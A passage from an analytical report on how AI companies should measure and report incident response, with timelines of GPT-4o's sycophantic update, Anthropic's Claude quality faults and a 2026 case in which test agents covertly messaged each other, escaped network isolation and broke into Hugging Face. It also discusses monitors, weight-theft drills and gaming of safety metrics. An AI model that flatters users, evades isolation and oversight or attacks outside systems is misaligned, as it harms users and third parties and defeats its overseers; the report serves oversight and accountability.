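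The VOID concludes that companies should stop using MTTR. Benninghoff (2025), in *Measuring Incident Duration*, agrees that the mean is a poor measure but thinks companies should keep recording durations. He simulated realistic incidents and compared their geometric means, which are less affected by extreme values. With 100 incidents before a change and 100 after it, the comparison detected a 10% reduction in duration only about 9% of the time, but a 50% reduction 97% of the time. Detecting the 10% reduction reliably took about 4,000 incidents before the change and 4,000 after it. A company with 100 incidents a year would need 80 years to collect all 8,000, although 80 such companies could do it in one year by pooling their data.

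The two sides differ partly because they make different assumptions about how common very long incidents are. Benninghoff assumes a lognormal distribution, in which extreme durations are rare enough for his method to work. *Surfing Complexity* assumes a power law, in which extremes are more common and the mean may take an impractical number of incidents to settle. VOID's 2022 data fitted a lognormal distribution at some companies but not at others. Under either assumption, an AI company with ten serious incidents a year has too few to detect anything but a drastic change.

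People still use mean time to recovery (MTTR). In Google's *This is Fine! with Colette Alexander and Clint Byrum* (2026), recorded at a conference for reliability engineers, two practitioners complain that a keynote speaker had just brought MTTR back. Alexander notes that a three-week incident may barely affect a business, while a ten-minute one can do serious damage.

### Alternatives to the mean

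Critics of MTTR most often recommend service level objectives, which are targets for what users receive, such as "99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days". An AI company could set one for its safeguards, such as "monitors check 99.9% of agent runs". Such a target suits frequent, minor failures better than rare, severe ones, because a company that meets it could still miss the one run in which an agent copies its own weights. VOID's researchers also warn, according to the trade publication CSO, that these objectives are backward-looking and don't capture near misses.

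They also suggest tracking how much effort an incident requires. A company can count the people, teams and tools involved, and how many staff it woke at night. Two four-hour incidents have the same recovery time, but one may have taken two engineers and the other 40 people from nine teams. A company that regularly needs 40 people may be unable to handle two incidents at once.

Nash also suggests counting how many people read incident reports and attend review meetings. At IBM, monthly incident meetings drew 85 to 100 people. Attendance shows interest in learning, but the recurrence rate is a better test of whether anything changed. Nash only suspects that organisations which study incidents this way perform better.

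Blameless, which sold incident management software, suggests keeping the averages but calculating them separately by severity, type of service or how a company discovered the problem. The incidents in each group are then more alike, but there are fewer of them. If a company splits ten incidents into five categories, each average is based on about two incidents.

A company with few incidents can list them all, with the duration, severity, contributing factors and unfinished repairs for each. Above the list, it can show the median and longest recovery times and the recovery rate. Readers can then see a 44-hour incident, for example, and ask what went wrong.

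### Where the comparison with software fails

Software engineers often recover from an incident by rolling back to the last version that worked. An AI company can do the same with a model, but restoring the older model doesn't undo what the newer one did. Suppose the newer model deleted files belonging to 200 customers, and only 190 of them have backups. The company fully restores the service and those 190 customers' files, but the other ten never get theirs back. The company should report the share of affected customers whose losses it has repaired (95% in this case) alongside the service's recovery time.

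Other damage is harder to trace. Customers may have built the agent's faulty code into their own products, or acted on a chatbot's dangerous advice weeks before anyone noticed the problem. The company can at least measure how long it takes to identify and warn everyone affected.

The older version may have the same fault. If bad training data caused the fault, every version trained on that data may have it. NIST advises checking backups for signs of compromise before using them. Engineers can scan a file for known malware, but they have no comparable scan for every unwanted behaviour a model may have learned.

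Unlike a server outage, a behavioural fault may also have no clear end. A model that encourages delusions may do so in one conversation in 10,000, and only when users phrase things a certain way. Retraining can make the behaviour rarer without removing it. The company then needs to choose an acceptable rate, a sample size and an observation period before it sees the results. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no cases.

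Under the 2016 NIST guide, a company that can't find every compromised copy of a system may stop active recovery once automated controls are in place to detect the remaining ones. An AI company could similarly close a behavioural incident once the behaviour occurs at an acceptable rate and a monitor is in place to detect it, as long as the company records the incident as "controlled" rather than "repaired".

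When model weights are stolen, the company's own copy still works, so there is nothing to restore. Performance stays at 100% and the resilience loss is zero. Recovery from the theft is never complete, so a mean recovery time has to leave it out, even though it may be the worst incident of the year. The recovery rate can include it as a failure. If one of ten incidents is a theft of weights, the rate can't exceed 90%. The times taken to cut off the thief's access and close the vulnerability belong under containment and repair.

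### Recovery drills

A company that has had one serious incident in two years can't calculate a useful recovery rate from it, but it can practise recovering. NIST's 2016 guide distinguishes exercises, such as talking through a scenario, from tests on real systems, such as disconnecting an important server to see whether a spare takes over. Tests can disrupt normal work, but the guide recommends using both because it is better to find a problem in a test than during an attack.

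For an AI developer, the most obvious test is withdrawing a model. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had tested doing this worldwide within 12 hours, but a yes or no reveals little. A more useful record would include:

- when the order came and when the last server stopped running the model
- whether the replacement worked with the current safety filters and monitors
- which steps failed or needed someone who was unavailable
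- who declared the test complete, and on what evidence
- when staff fixed the problems they found

Drills also avoid some of the difficulty with mean recovery times, because the company can repeat the same task. Suppose five practice withdrawals take between 50 and 70 minutes, and five more take between 35 and 45 after the company automates part of the process. If nothing had changed, all five later drills would be faster than all five earlier ones only about once in 250 times. Some of the improvement may come from staff getting faster with practice rather than from the automation. Changing the team from drill to drill would help separate the two effects.

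Success in drills is limited evidence about real incidents. If staff meet the 12-hour limit in ten out of ten drills, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from about 69% to 100%, and this applies only to incidents that resemble the drills. Staff who know the date will prepare by clearing their calendars and charging their laptops. They also know what has gone wrong, whereas in a real incident they may spend most of the time finding out. An organiser can make the drill more realistic by choosing a random time, planting a harmless fault for the monitors to detect and telling one key person not to answer the phone. A company should keep drill results separate from those of real incidents, because otherwise it could raise its recovery rate by running easy drills.

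When an incident could cause irreversible damage, a drill should test whether staff can contain it before the damage is done. One terabyte of model weights takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If staff need 40 minutes to notice a simulated theft and cut the connection, a real thief would have finished long before. A faster response might not close that gap, but an automatic limit on outgoing data could, since the copy would take about 22 hours at a hundredth of the speed.

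## Working out the figures for three AI incidents

An organiser can time a drill to the minute, but after a real incident the company has to reconstruct the times from logs and memories, and outsiders see only what it publishes. OpenAI and Anthropic have published dated accounts of three incidents: an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, faults that degraded Claude's answers, and a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. None of the accounts includes the time at which someone with the authority to act first learned of the problem, so nobody outside the companies can calculate a full time-to-escalation. Outsiders can work out other intervals, at least as ranges.

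Many of the entries below are dates without times, so the interval between two of them can be almost a day longer or shorter than the difference between the dates. An interval from Thursday to Sunday, for example, could be anything from just over two days to just under four.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

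| Point | When |
|---|---|
| Expert testers say the model feels slightly off | Before release, date missing |
| The people deciding on the release learn of these doubts | Before release, date missing |
| Release begins | Thursday 24 April |
| Release reaches all users | Friday 25 April |
| First complaint from a user | Missing |
| OpenAI recognises the problem | By Sunday 27 April |
| New standing instructions to the model reduce the effect | Late on Sunday 27 April |
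| OpenAI starts restoring the previous version | Monday 28 April |
| Previous version fully restored | About 24 hours later |

OpenAI recognised the problem within four days of starting the release. It contained much of the harm after three to four days and finished restoring the previous version after four to six. Measured from the Sunday instead, full restoration took one to three days.

OpenAI gave the Future of Life Institute this case as its example of a worldwide withdrawal, but the rollback alone took about twice the institute's 12 hours. OpenAI says it needed the time to keep the service stable. It might move faster in an emergency, but this case doesn't show that it can.

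It is also unclear whether staff or users noticed the problem first after the release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the model's behaviour to Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback. OpenAI probably knew by then, and other users may have complained earlier.

### A warning that OpenAI heard and overruled

The testers' doubts reached the people who could have stopped the release, but OpenAI released the update anyway. The testers' time-to-escalation may have been very short, and a survey might have found that they felt free to speak.

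OpenAI had reasons to release the model. It had done well in the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The testers had only an impression that something was odd. Some of them were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had explicitly flagged. If a company cancelled every release that seemed odd to a tester, it might release very little.

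But the favourable evidence had little bearing on this fault. None of the pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The user trial measured what people liked, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the model more sycophantic. The trial therefore relied on much the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem. The testers' impressions did not rely on that approval, which was a good reason to give them more weight.

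OpenAI later described the release as "the wrong call" and promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the evidence is only qualitative. To check whether such a promise changes anything, a company has to record the concerns it overrules and what happens next. Suppose testers have doubts about ten of 40 updates, and managers release eight of the ten unchanged. If three of those eight cause an incident (38%), compared with two of the 30 that raised no doubts (7%), managers should probably listen to the testers more. If the two rates are similar, the testers' doubts are poor predictors of incidents. The GPT-4o case can't show how well testers' doubts predict incidents, because it became public only after the testers turned out to be right.

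### The faults in Claude

In August and September 2025, three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic reports no safety failure, but the case is useful here because the faults overlapped and ended at different times for different customers.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third was a hidden bug in how the system picked the next word, and a change by Anthropic had exposed it. The dates come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* and the status notices in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025).

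| Point | Wrong servers | Stray characters | Word selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault begins | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August |
| First user report of this fault | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Person with authority informed | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Anthropic's own products repaired | From 4 September, complete by 16 September | 2 September | 4 or 5 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |
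| Other companies' platforms repaired | Google Cloud by 16 September, Amazon Bedrock unfinished | Not affected | Not affected |
| Days from start to repair | 30 to 42, longer on Bedrock | 8 | 9 to 11 (Haiku 3.5), 17 or 18 (Opus 3) |

Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation in "late August". If that means between 21 and 31 August, the first fault had lasted 16 to 26 days when the investigation began, and Anthropic started to roll out a repair 4 to 14 days later. In a status notice posted on 9 September, Anthropic said it had opened an incident "last week", which would mean 31 August or later. The two statements may describe different steps, such as an informal look at the complaints and a formal incident. Either way, most of the delay in starting a repair came before the investigation.

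Anthropic gives several reasons for this. Its tests didn't pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed contradictory. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect the rise with a routine change they had made that day to how the system distributes requests. Privacy rules also caused delay by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Those rules protect users, and a company shouldn't remove them just to improve its recognition time.

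The depth of the disruption is harder to establish than its length. The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests and reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. If the share had stayed at 0.8% for all 30 days, the loss would have been 24 percentage-point-days (0.8 × 30). If every hour from 29 August had been as bad as the worst one, the loss would have been about 115 (0.8 × 24 + 16 × 6). The true figure is between these two, and nobody outside Anthropic can narrow that range without daily shares.

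Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on 17 September, while the repair on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, was still under way. The notice was accurate because it covers only Anthropic's own products, but a customer using Claude through Bedrock would still have been waiting for the repair.

A summary could count these faults as one incident that lasted at least 42 days, or as three incidents with a median duration of 17 or 18 days. It could also count one of the faults twice. Willison (2025) notes that Anthropic had already reported a 56.5-hour fault in Opus 4 and 4.1. This may well be the stray-character fault, since the duration fits the period when that fault affected those models, which was 25 to 28 August according to the later account.

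### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. Instead, they exchanged messages through an internal service that supplied them with software, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

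Most of the times below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The times of the first and last actions at Hugging Face come from that company's timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Point | When (UTC, 2026) |
|---|---|
| Agents first reach the internet through the service | 26 May, 18:24 |
| An OpenAI team notices agents' messages and forbidden internet access | Around 26 May, exact date missing |
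| A monitor raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 27 June, time missing |
| Responders open a security incident after the service fails | 5 July, 19:50 |
| A rebuilt service comes online | 6 July, 01:16 |
| Agents reach the internet again | 8 July, 00:06 |
| First action at Hugging Face | 9 July, 02:28 |
| Hugging Face detects the break-in | Exact time missing |
| Last action at Hugging Face, after it cut off access | 13 July, 14:14 |
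| Hugging Face announces the break-in | 16 July |
| OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data | 16 or 17 July |
| A monitor alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems | 19 July, 12:03 |
| Person with authority to stop the tests informed | Missing |
| OpenAI begins stopping the tests | 19 July, 17:37 |
| OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face | 20 July, time missing |
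| OpenAI announces its involvement | 21 July |

The date of OpenAI's question to Hugging Face is uncertain. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts it on 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI staff, but the technical report puts it on 17 July.

The time from warning to action depends heavily on which warning it is measured from. OpenAI began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July, about 22 days after the alert on 27 June, and about 54 days after the team's observation in late May.

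The shortest figure measures how long OpenAI took to react to an alert about its own systems, when nobody there had connected the alert to Hugging Face. Even that reaction was slow compared with the agents, which gained control of more of OpenAI's infrastructure during those hours. The longest figure starts before the break-in, with agents in earlier training runs, so it measures how long a warning about the weakness went without an adequate response.

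The 22-day figure is probably the most useful for judging escalation. The June alert concerned the same kind of test, and the responders worked out that agents were using the service as a message board. Eight days later, when the service failed, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still didn't know the message board existed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that these leaders were unaware of the significance of agents communicating with one another. At least two groups of staff had seen the warning signs, but the information hadn't reached the people who needed it, or they hadn't understood it.

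As with GPT-4o, staff considered a warning and let the work continue. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff gave that advice, who had the final say or how many similar alerts they handled that month. If dozens were harmless, the advice may have been reasonable at the time. OpenAI concedes only that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The incident in early July should count as having recurred, although it would look like a success on a chart of recovery times. Responders had a rebuilt service online 5 hours and 26 minutes after opening the incident. They had blocked the weakness they knew about, but agents found another and were back on the internet less than 47 hours later. The technical cause was different, but agents could again reach the internet through the software service.

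Hugging Face stopped the break-in almost six days before OpenAI's alert. The agents had been active there for up to four and a half days, or about two and a half counting from 11 July, the date OpenAI gives for the first confirmed disclosure of confidential data from Hugging Face's servers. Much of the activity took place over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Slow weekend alerts may have added to the delay.

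OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This was true of the activity on 19 July, but readers could easily have concluded that OpenAI had discovered the break-in. Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) reports that OpenAI learned of its agents' role only a week after the event.

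The independent investigation can't confirm OpenAI's escalation times. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the research organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and focused on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were outside their scope, and they didn't see its report before publication. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, apart from redactions they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their findings are consistent with one of OpenAI's times, that of the first message, which OpenAI records at 16:01 on 8 July. Wijk and colleagues date the main message board to that evening and mention another that agents had set up about five hours earlier. OpenAI is the only source for the May observation and the June and July alerts.

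Recovery has no single date. By 16 July Hugging Face had closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, but was still checking whether the break-in had affected customers' data. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the model family involved was shut down, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version. For two weeks OpenAI stopped training the latest models it intended to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of research tasks were still on hold in mid-August, partly because of concerns about a newer model's abilities.

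OpenAI's products kept working throughout, so its customers noticed none of this. Part of the damage to Hugging Face is permanent because the agents copied some of its private code.

### Comparing the three cases

| | GPT-4o | Claude | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest stage that outsiders can estimate | Probably release to recognition, up to 4 days | Start of the first fault to investigation, about 16 to 26 days | Staff noticing to leaders understanding, at least 40 days |
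| Who noticed first | Testers, without identifying the fault | Users | OpenAI staff saw early signs, and Hugging Face detected the break-in |
| What counted as recovery | Previous version back in use | Repairs to Anthropic's own products | No single end point |

In the Claude and Hugging Face cases, and probably in the GPT-4o case, the companies took longer to recognize a serious problem than to take their first effective step against it once they had. Faster rollbacks would have helped less than better tests or a reliable way to pass on odd observations. The missing times could change these conclusions, though. If GPT-4o's testers voiced their doubts two weeks before the release, the longest delay in that case came before any user saw the update.

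The figures can't show which company handles incidents better, because the cases differ in kind and severity, and nobody has published how many other incidents each company had or how quickly it dealt with them. Two of the three cases come from OpenAI, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

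A ranking would also penalise companies that disclose more. OpenAI's worst figures exist only because it disclosed the May observation and the June alert, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* then focused on those two events. If OpenAI had left them out, its record would begin with the service failure in July, and the delay would look at least a week shorter. The table of key events at the end of OpenAI's technical report lists many of the agents' actions to the minute but omits both events, which are the two most important for measuring escalation.

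### What future incident reports should include

Eight fields would fill most of the gaps in these three records:

| Field | What to record | What is missing or unclear in the three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and scale | Products affected, number of separate faults, and share of requests or systems affected each day | Daily shares for Claude |
| Start | Earliest and latest possible time, in UTC | Start of Claude's third fault |
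| First recognition | Time, and whether it was by staff, a user or another company | First complaint about GPT-4o |
| Earlier warnings | Date, recipient's role and response | Whom the OpenAI team told in May |
| Authority informed | Time, and the person's role | Time missing in all three |
| Decisions | Time, decision-maker's role and reasons, including decisions to carry on | Why on-call staff let the test continue in June |
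| Recovery | Times of containment, restored service and repaired cause for each product, and any permanent losses | When Bedrock customers got the repair |
| Evidence | Whether each time comes from a log, an interview or an estimate, and who checked it | Independent checks of OpenAI's alerts |

A company can fill in these fields without naming employees or explaining how an attack worked. Specifying the time zone helps because companies mix them. Anthropic's notice of 9 September went out at 00:15 UTC, when it was still 8 September in California.

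OpenAI may soon have more of this information. It plans to define which model behaviour staff must escalate, and who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. If it also records when each step happens, its next report could include a real time-to-escalation. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. Those researchers would need information about the company's response as well as the agents' logs, or the escalation times would again go unchecked.

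If a company doesn't know a time, it should write "unknown". If it knows the time but won't publish it, it should write "withheld". If it leaves the field blank, readers can't tell whether it has no record of the time or chose not to publish it.

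## Reporting the figures without misreading or distorting them

Directors can't read every incident record, so someone has to condense a quarter's records into a page. Readers of that page may mistake random variation for a trend. Staff who know their managers watch a figure may also find ways to improve it without making anything safer.

### A one-page quarterly report

An invented AI company with 600 staff might give its board this page:

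| Figure | July to September | April to June | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who say they could report a failed safety test without harming their career | 85% of 240 replies (40% responded) | 75% of 360 replies (60% responded) | Do staff expect punishment for speaking up? |
| Safety concerns raised | 6 | 14 | Do staff report what they notice? |
| Rule violations in a random audit of 1,000 agent runs | 20 | 19 | How much is there to notice? |
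| Incidents | 8 | 4 | How often do safeguards fail? |
| Time-to-escalation | 5 within 4 hours, 2 within 24 hours, 1 never escalated | 2 within 4 hours, 1 within 24 hours, 1 after 30 hours | Do warnings arrive in time? |
| Recovery time | 5 within a day, 1 within three days, 2 still open after three days | 2 within a day, 1 within three days, 1 after five days | How long does the harm or danger last? |
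| Unfinished corrective actions | 9 of 24 due | 3 of 15 due | Does the company fix the causes it finds? |

The page shows the spread of times because one very long recovery can distort an average. It should also list any definitions that have changed since the previous quarter.

A director in a hurry might think this was a good quarter. The survey score rose by ten points, staff raised fewer concerns, and seven of the eight incidents reached someone with authority within a day. But the number of people who said they could safely report a failed test fell from 270 to 204, because 120 fewer people replied. Certain combinations of figures should prompt an inquiry:

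| Combination | Possible explanation | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Higher survey score, lower response rate | Worried staff have stopped answering | Response rates by department |
| Fewer concerns, as many violations in the audit | Staff notice less or keep quiet | Whether anyone had opened the logs of those violations |
| Faster escalation, but some cases never escalated | Staff pass on only the obvious cases | Who first saw the cases that went no further |
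| More recoveries within a day, more overdue corrective actions | Teams restore the service and leave the cause | Whether the same contributing factors have returned |
| Fewer severe incidents, more lowered severity ratings | Managers are relabelling incidents | A fresh rating by someone who hasn't seen the first one |

The invented report contains the first four combinations. Each could have an innocent explanation. For example, many staff may have been on holiday when the survey was open.

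### Whether a doubled count means anything

The company had four incidents in one quarter and eight in the next. If the underlying risk was the same in both, each of the 12 incidents was equally likely to fall in either quarter, as in 12 tosses of a coin. Of the 4,096 possible sequences of tosses, 1,588 have at least eight heads or at least eight tails, so the probability of a split at least this uneven is about 0.39. This calculation is a two-sided exact test.

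Chance alone would produce a change this large about two times in five, so the doubling is weak evidence that the company became less safe. It is also weak evidence that nothing changed, because the 95% confidence interval for the change in the underlying rate runs from a fall of almost half to a ninefold rise. Incidents would have to rise from 4 to 13 for the probability to drop below the usual threshold of 0.05. A doubling is stronger evidence when the numbers are larger, since chance would produce a change as large as one from 40 to 80 less than once in a thousand times.

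The test assumes that incidents are independent and that the company did the same amount of risky work in both quarters. If it ran twice as many agents in the second quarter, it should have expected eight incidents. If one faulty update caused five of the eight, the test overstates how much evidence they provide.

Directors who watch many figures will also see false alarms. Comparing seven figures every quarter makes 28 comparisons a year. If nothing had changed, and each comparison independently had a 5% chance of looking significant, at least one would look significant in about 76% of years.

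The company should still investigate each incident even if the probability is high. With so few incidents, it will learn more from the causes of each one than from the total.

### What researchers found when they tested injury rates

Many American companies judge their safety by a rate with the same weakness. The total recordable incident rate is:

rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

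The 200,000 hours equal about 100 people working full-time for a year. A recordable injury or illness is one that needs more than first aid or leads to, for example, days off work. A cut that needs four stitches therefore counts as much as a death, and a near miss that could have killed someone doesn't count.

Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR*, tested the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) on 15 years of monthly records from ten construction organisations. Their best model predicted the observed rate in 2% to 4% of trials, so they call the rate 96% to 98% random. They needed at least 100 months of data to predict future rates reasonably well. They also found no association between changes in the rate and deaths.

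A company with one injury in 200,000 hours would report a rate of 1.00, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 5.66. If it has two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, the increase isn't statistically significant. The company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time staff for a year, to justify reporting that rate to even one decimal place.

The paper reports a dataset of 3.26 trillion hours, which can't be right. Ten organisations would have needed more than 100 million full-time workers between them, so the true figure is probably 3.26 billion. The confidence intervals don't depend on this total.

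The finding about deaths is less certain, because deaths are rare and a real link is easy to miss. *Safety Metrics*, from the safety trade magazine SHP, cites research using a very large dataset on US mines, which found strong evidence that traditional lagging indicators can predict fatal events. The two findings may be compatible, since a link that appears across an industry can be undetectable in one company's quarterly figures.

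An AI company can't make a small incident count more precise by dividing it by the number of agent runs. Relative to its size, a rate based on four incidents in a million runs is as uncertain as one based on four in a thousand. In both cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter of the observed rate to two and a half times that rate.

*Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) proposes assessing the safeguards themselves. An AI company could check every quarter whether logging and network restrictions worked in 1,000 randomly chosen runs. It would have 1,000 observations to learn from, even in a quarter without incidents.

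### How targets distort the figures

If the board ties managers' bonuses to the quarterly page, a manager may be able to raise the survey score by improving how the team treats bad news, or by telling the team before the survey that a low score will bring an unpleasant review. The outside firm that runs the survey can ask whether anyone told staff how to answer, and look for teams whose answers suddenly become almost identical.

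If a bonus requires fewer than three severe incidents, a manager with five can relabel three of them as moderate. This happens with injuries too, and SHP names misclassified severity and under-reporting as the main biases in injury rates. To detect relabelling, the company can have someone outside the team re-rate a random sample of incidents without seeing the original ratings.

A target for recovery time encourages early closure. A team with a three-day limit can close a nine-day incident on the third day, open a new one for the same problem, and do this again on the sixth. The records then contain three incidents of three days each, and the average recovery time falls from nine days to three. The number of incidents triples, which is one reason to report both figures together.

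Rewarding a low number of reports discourages staff from making them, and setting a minimum number leads them to write reports to fill the quota. Either way, the count stops being a useful sign of what staff have noticed.

Removing the bonus helps, but using a figure to decide promotions or launches creates similar pressure. The company could instead reward managers for investigating thoroughly and fixing causes, and have someone outside the team check the work.

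### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, a blowout at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people, injured 17 and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP was leasing from Transocean. According to Aubrey Daniels International's *Employees Have Spoken…Fear and Failed Leadership Prove Disastrous in Safety*, a Transocean spokesperson said that the rig had gone seven years without a lost-time incident, meaning an injury that keeps someone off work. Much of that record was probably genuine, since serious injuries are hard to hide, but avoiding falls and crushed fingers is a different task from controlling a well.

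Transocean's company-wide figures were also a poor guide to major hazards. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reproduces the company's results to October 2009, which show an injury rate of 0.85 against a target of less than 0.82, and four deaths against a target of zero. Anyone who looked only at the injury rate would have thought the company had narrowly missed its goal.

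Transocean also counted observation cards, on which crew members described safe or unsafe behaviour, as a leading indicator. Everyone had to submit one a day. At that rate, the 79 Transocean employees on board on the day of the blowout would have submitted about 7,000 cards a quarter. Crew members said the rule produced unnecessary observations that diluted real concerns, and that safety meetings discussed the number of cards rather than their content. Some hesitated to write about a colleague because they had seen people lose their jobs over a card.

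Transocean had commissioned a review of its safety culture from Lloyd's Register, a company that inspects and certifies ships and industrial equipment. Two inspectors visited the rig from 12 to 16 March 2010 and held focus groups and interviews with at least 40 workers, according to the law firm Parker Waichman, which cites *The New York Times*. In the most worrying result, only 46.3% of participants felt they could report a risky situation without fear of reprisal if they had caused it themselves, such as by dropping something, according to *Study*, a report for CNN (Chernoff, 2010).

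In another, much better result, almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns and expected action if the matter was within the rig's immediate control, according to *Fear Kills* (Government Executive, 2010). The crew could apparently complain about a hazard more safely than admit a mistake. A single question about "speaking up" would have missed this difference. Some workers also thought that drilling took priority over planned maintenance, according to *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (Urbina, 2010).

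The Chemical Safety Board cites slides that described the fear of discipline and the problem with the cards at a closing meeting on 16 March, five weeks before the blowout. The summary report for Transocean's North America division is dated 2 July, ten weeks after the blowout. A company that waits for the final report or the next quarterly page may therefore receive an urgent finding too late.

The survey revealed a serious problem that the rig's injury record did not, but it did not predict the blowout and can't show that fear caused it. The board's account of the crew's work that day emphasises confirmation bias, gaps in communication and too many simultaneous tasks.

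When the board presented its early findings in 2012, Transocean said it was gratified that the board had recognised its commitment to personal safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012). BP said it had made substantial changes since the accident. The board's criticism, like the Baker report's, concerned major hazards, so Transocean's reply did little to answer it.

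### The objection to treating culture as an instrument

Kroll and colleagues warn that management can't install a safety culture, because such a culture grows out of an organisation's history, norms and distribution of power. Managers who copy parts of a safety culture therefore can't predict the effects.

A company might appoint an official dissenter to argue against every launch, but experiments with devil's advocates have found limited effects when the dissent isn't authentic or colleagues regard it as a formality. Audits can also become rituals that create the appearance of control. By the same reasoning, a company that sets out to raise its psychological safety score from 75% to 85% may end up managing the score rather than improving psychological safety.

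A measure can expose a problem without capturing the whole culture. In September 2009, seven months before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, Transocean's president, Steven Newman, wrote to senior managers that he was not convinced the company had the right leading indicators. Those it used were "all just different incident metrics". He suggested asking rig managers how many tasks had gone ahead without a planning discussion. He expected them to answer zero, and then he could ask, "how do you KNOW that?" He thought they could answer properly only by going out on deck and looking.

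Newman's figure would have been unreliable, as he admitted, but it would have started a useful conversation. The Lloyd's Register survey shows, however, that exposing a problem isn't enough to fix it. The survey revealed the crew's fear, but the Chemical Safety Board criticised managers for not addressing the crew's concerns about the cards.

Kroll and colleagues still support some measurement. They want researchers to test whether safety practices and metrics work, and they praise the "error budget" used by large technology platforms. Under an error budget, a company decides in advance how much downtime it will tolerate, and engineers can delay new features once a service exceeds that amount. Leaders can often override the delay, but they then have to explain their decision in a review.

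An AI company could set a similar budget for failures that monitors detect automatically. Basing the budget on staff reports would be risky, because every report would bring the team closer to a delayed launch and give colleagues a reason to keep quiet. The objection is therefore strongest when a company uses a figure as a target, and much weaker when it uses the figure only as a prompt to look more closely.

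### One score or several

A single combined score saves directors time, and managers can't pick out only the favourable figures. Suppose the invented company averages four percentages:

| | July to September | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who feel able to report | 85% | 75% |
| Incidents escalated within 24 hours | 87.5% | 75% |
| Incidents recovered within three days | 75% | 75% |
| Corrective actions finished | 62.5% | 80% |
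| Average | 77.5% | 76.25% |

The score rises slightly in a quarter when incidents doubled, one case was never escalated and the number of overdue repairs tripled. If corrective actions count twice as much as the other figures, the score falls from 77% to 74.5%. Whether the company appears to be improving or declining therefore depends on weights that have no established basis.

Separate figures are better for a board, even though they take longer to read. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2023) summarises research on construction safety that recommends several metrics because each has limitations. The board can save time by agreeing in advance which results need an explanation, such as any case that nobody escalated or any repair more than 60 days late.

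### Who should collect the figures

| Collector | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Know the work and can act at once | Judge their own performance |
| Independent internal team | Can see all the records and compare teams | Still depends on the company for pay and promotion |
| Outside auditor | Staff may speak more freely | The company usually chooses and pays the auditor |
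| Regulator | May be able to demand records and compare companies | Inspects rarely and may keep its findings confidential |

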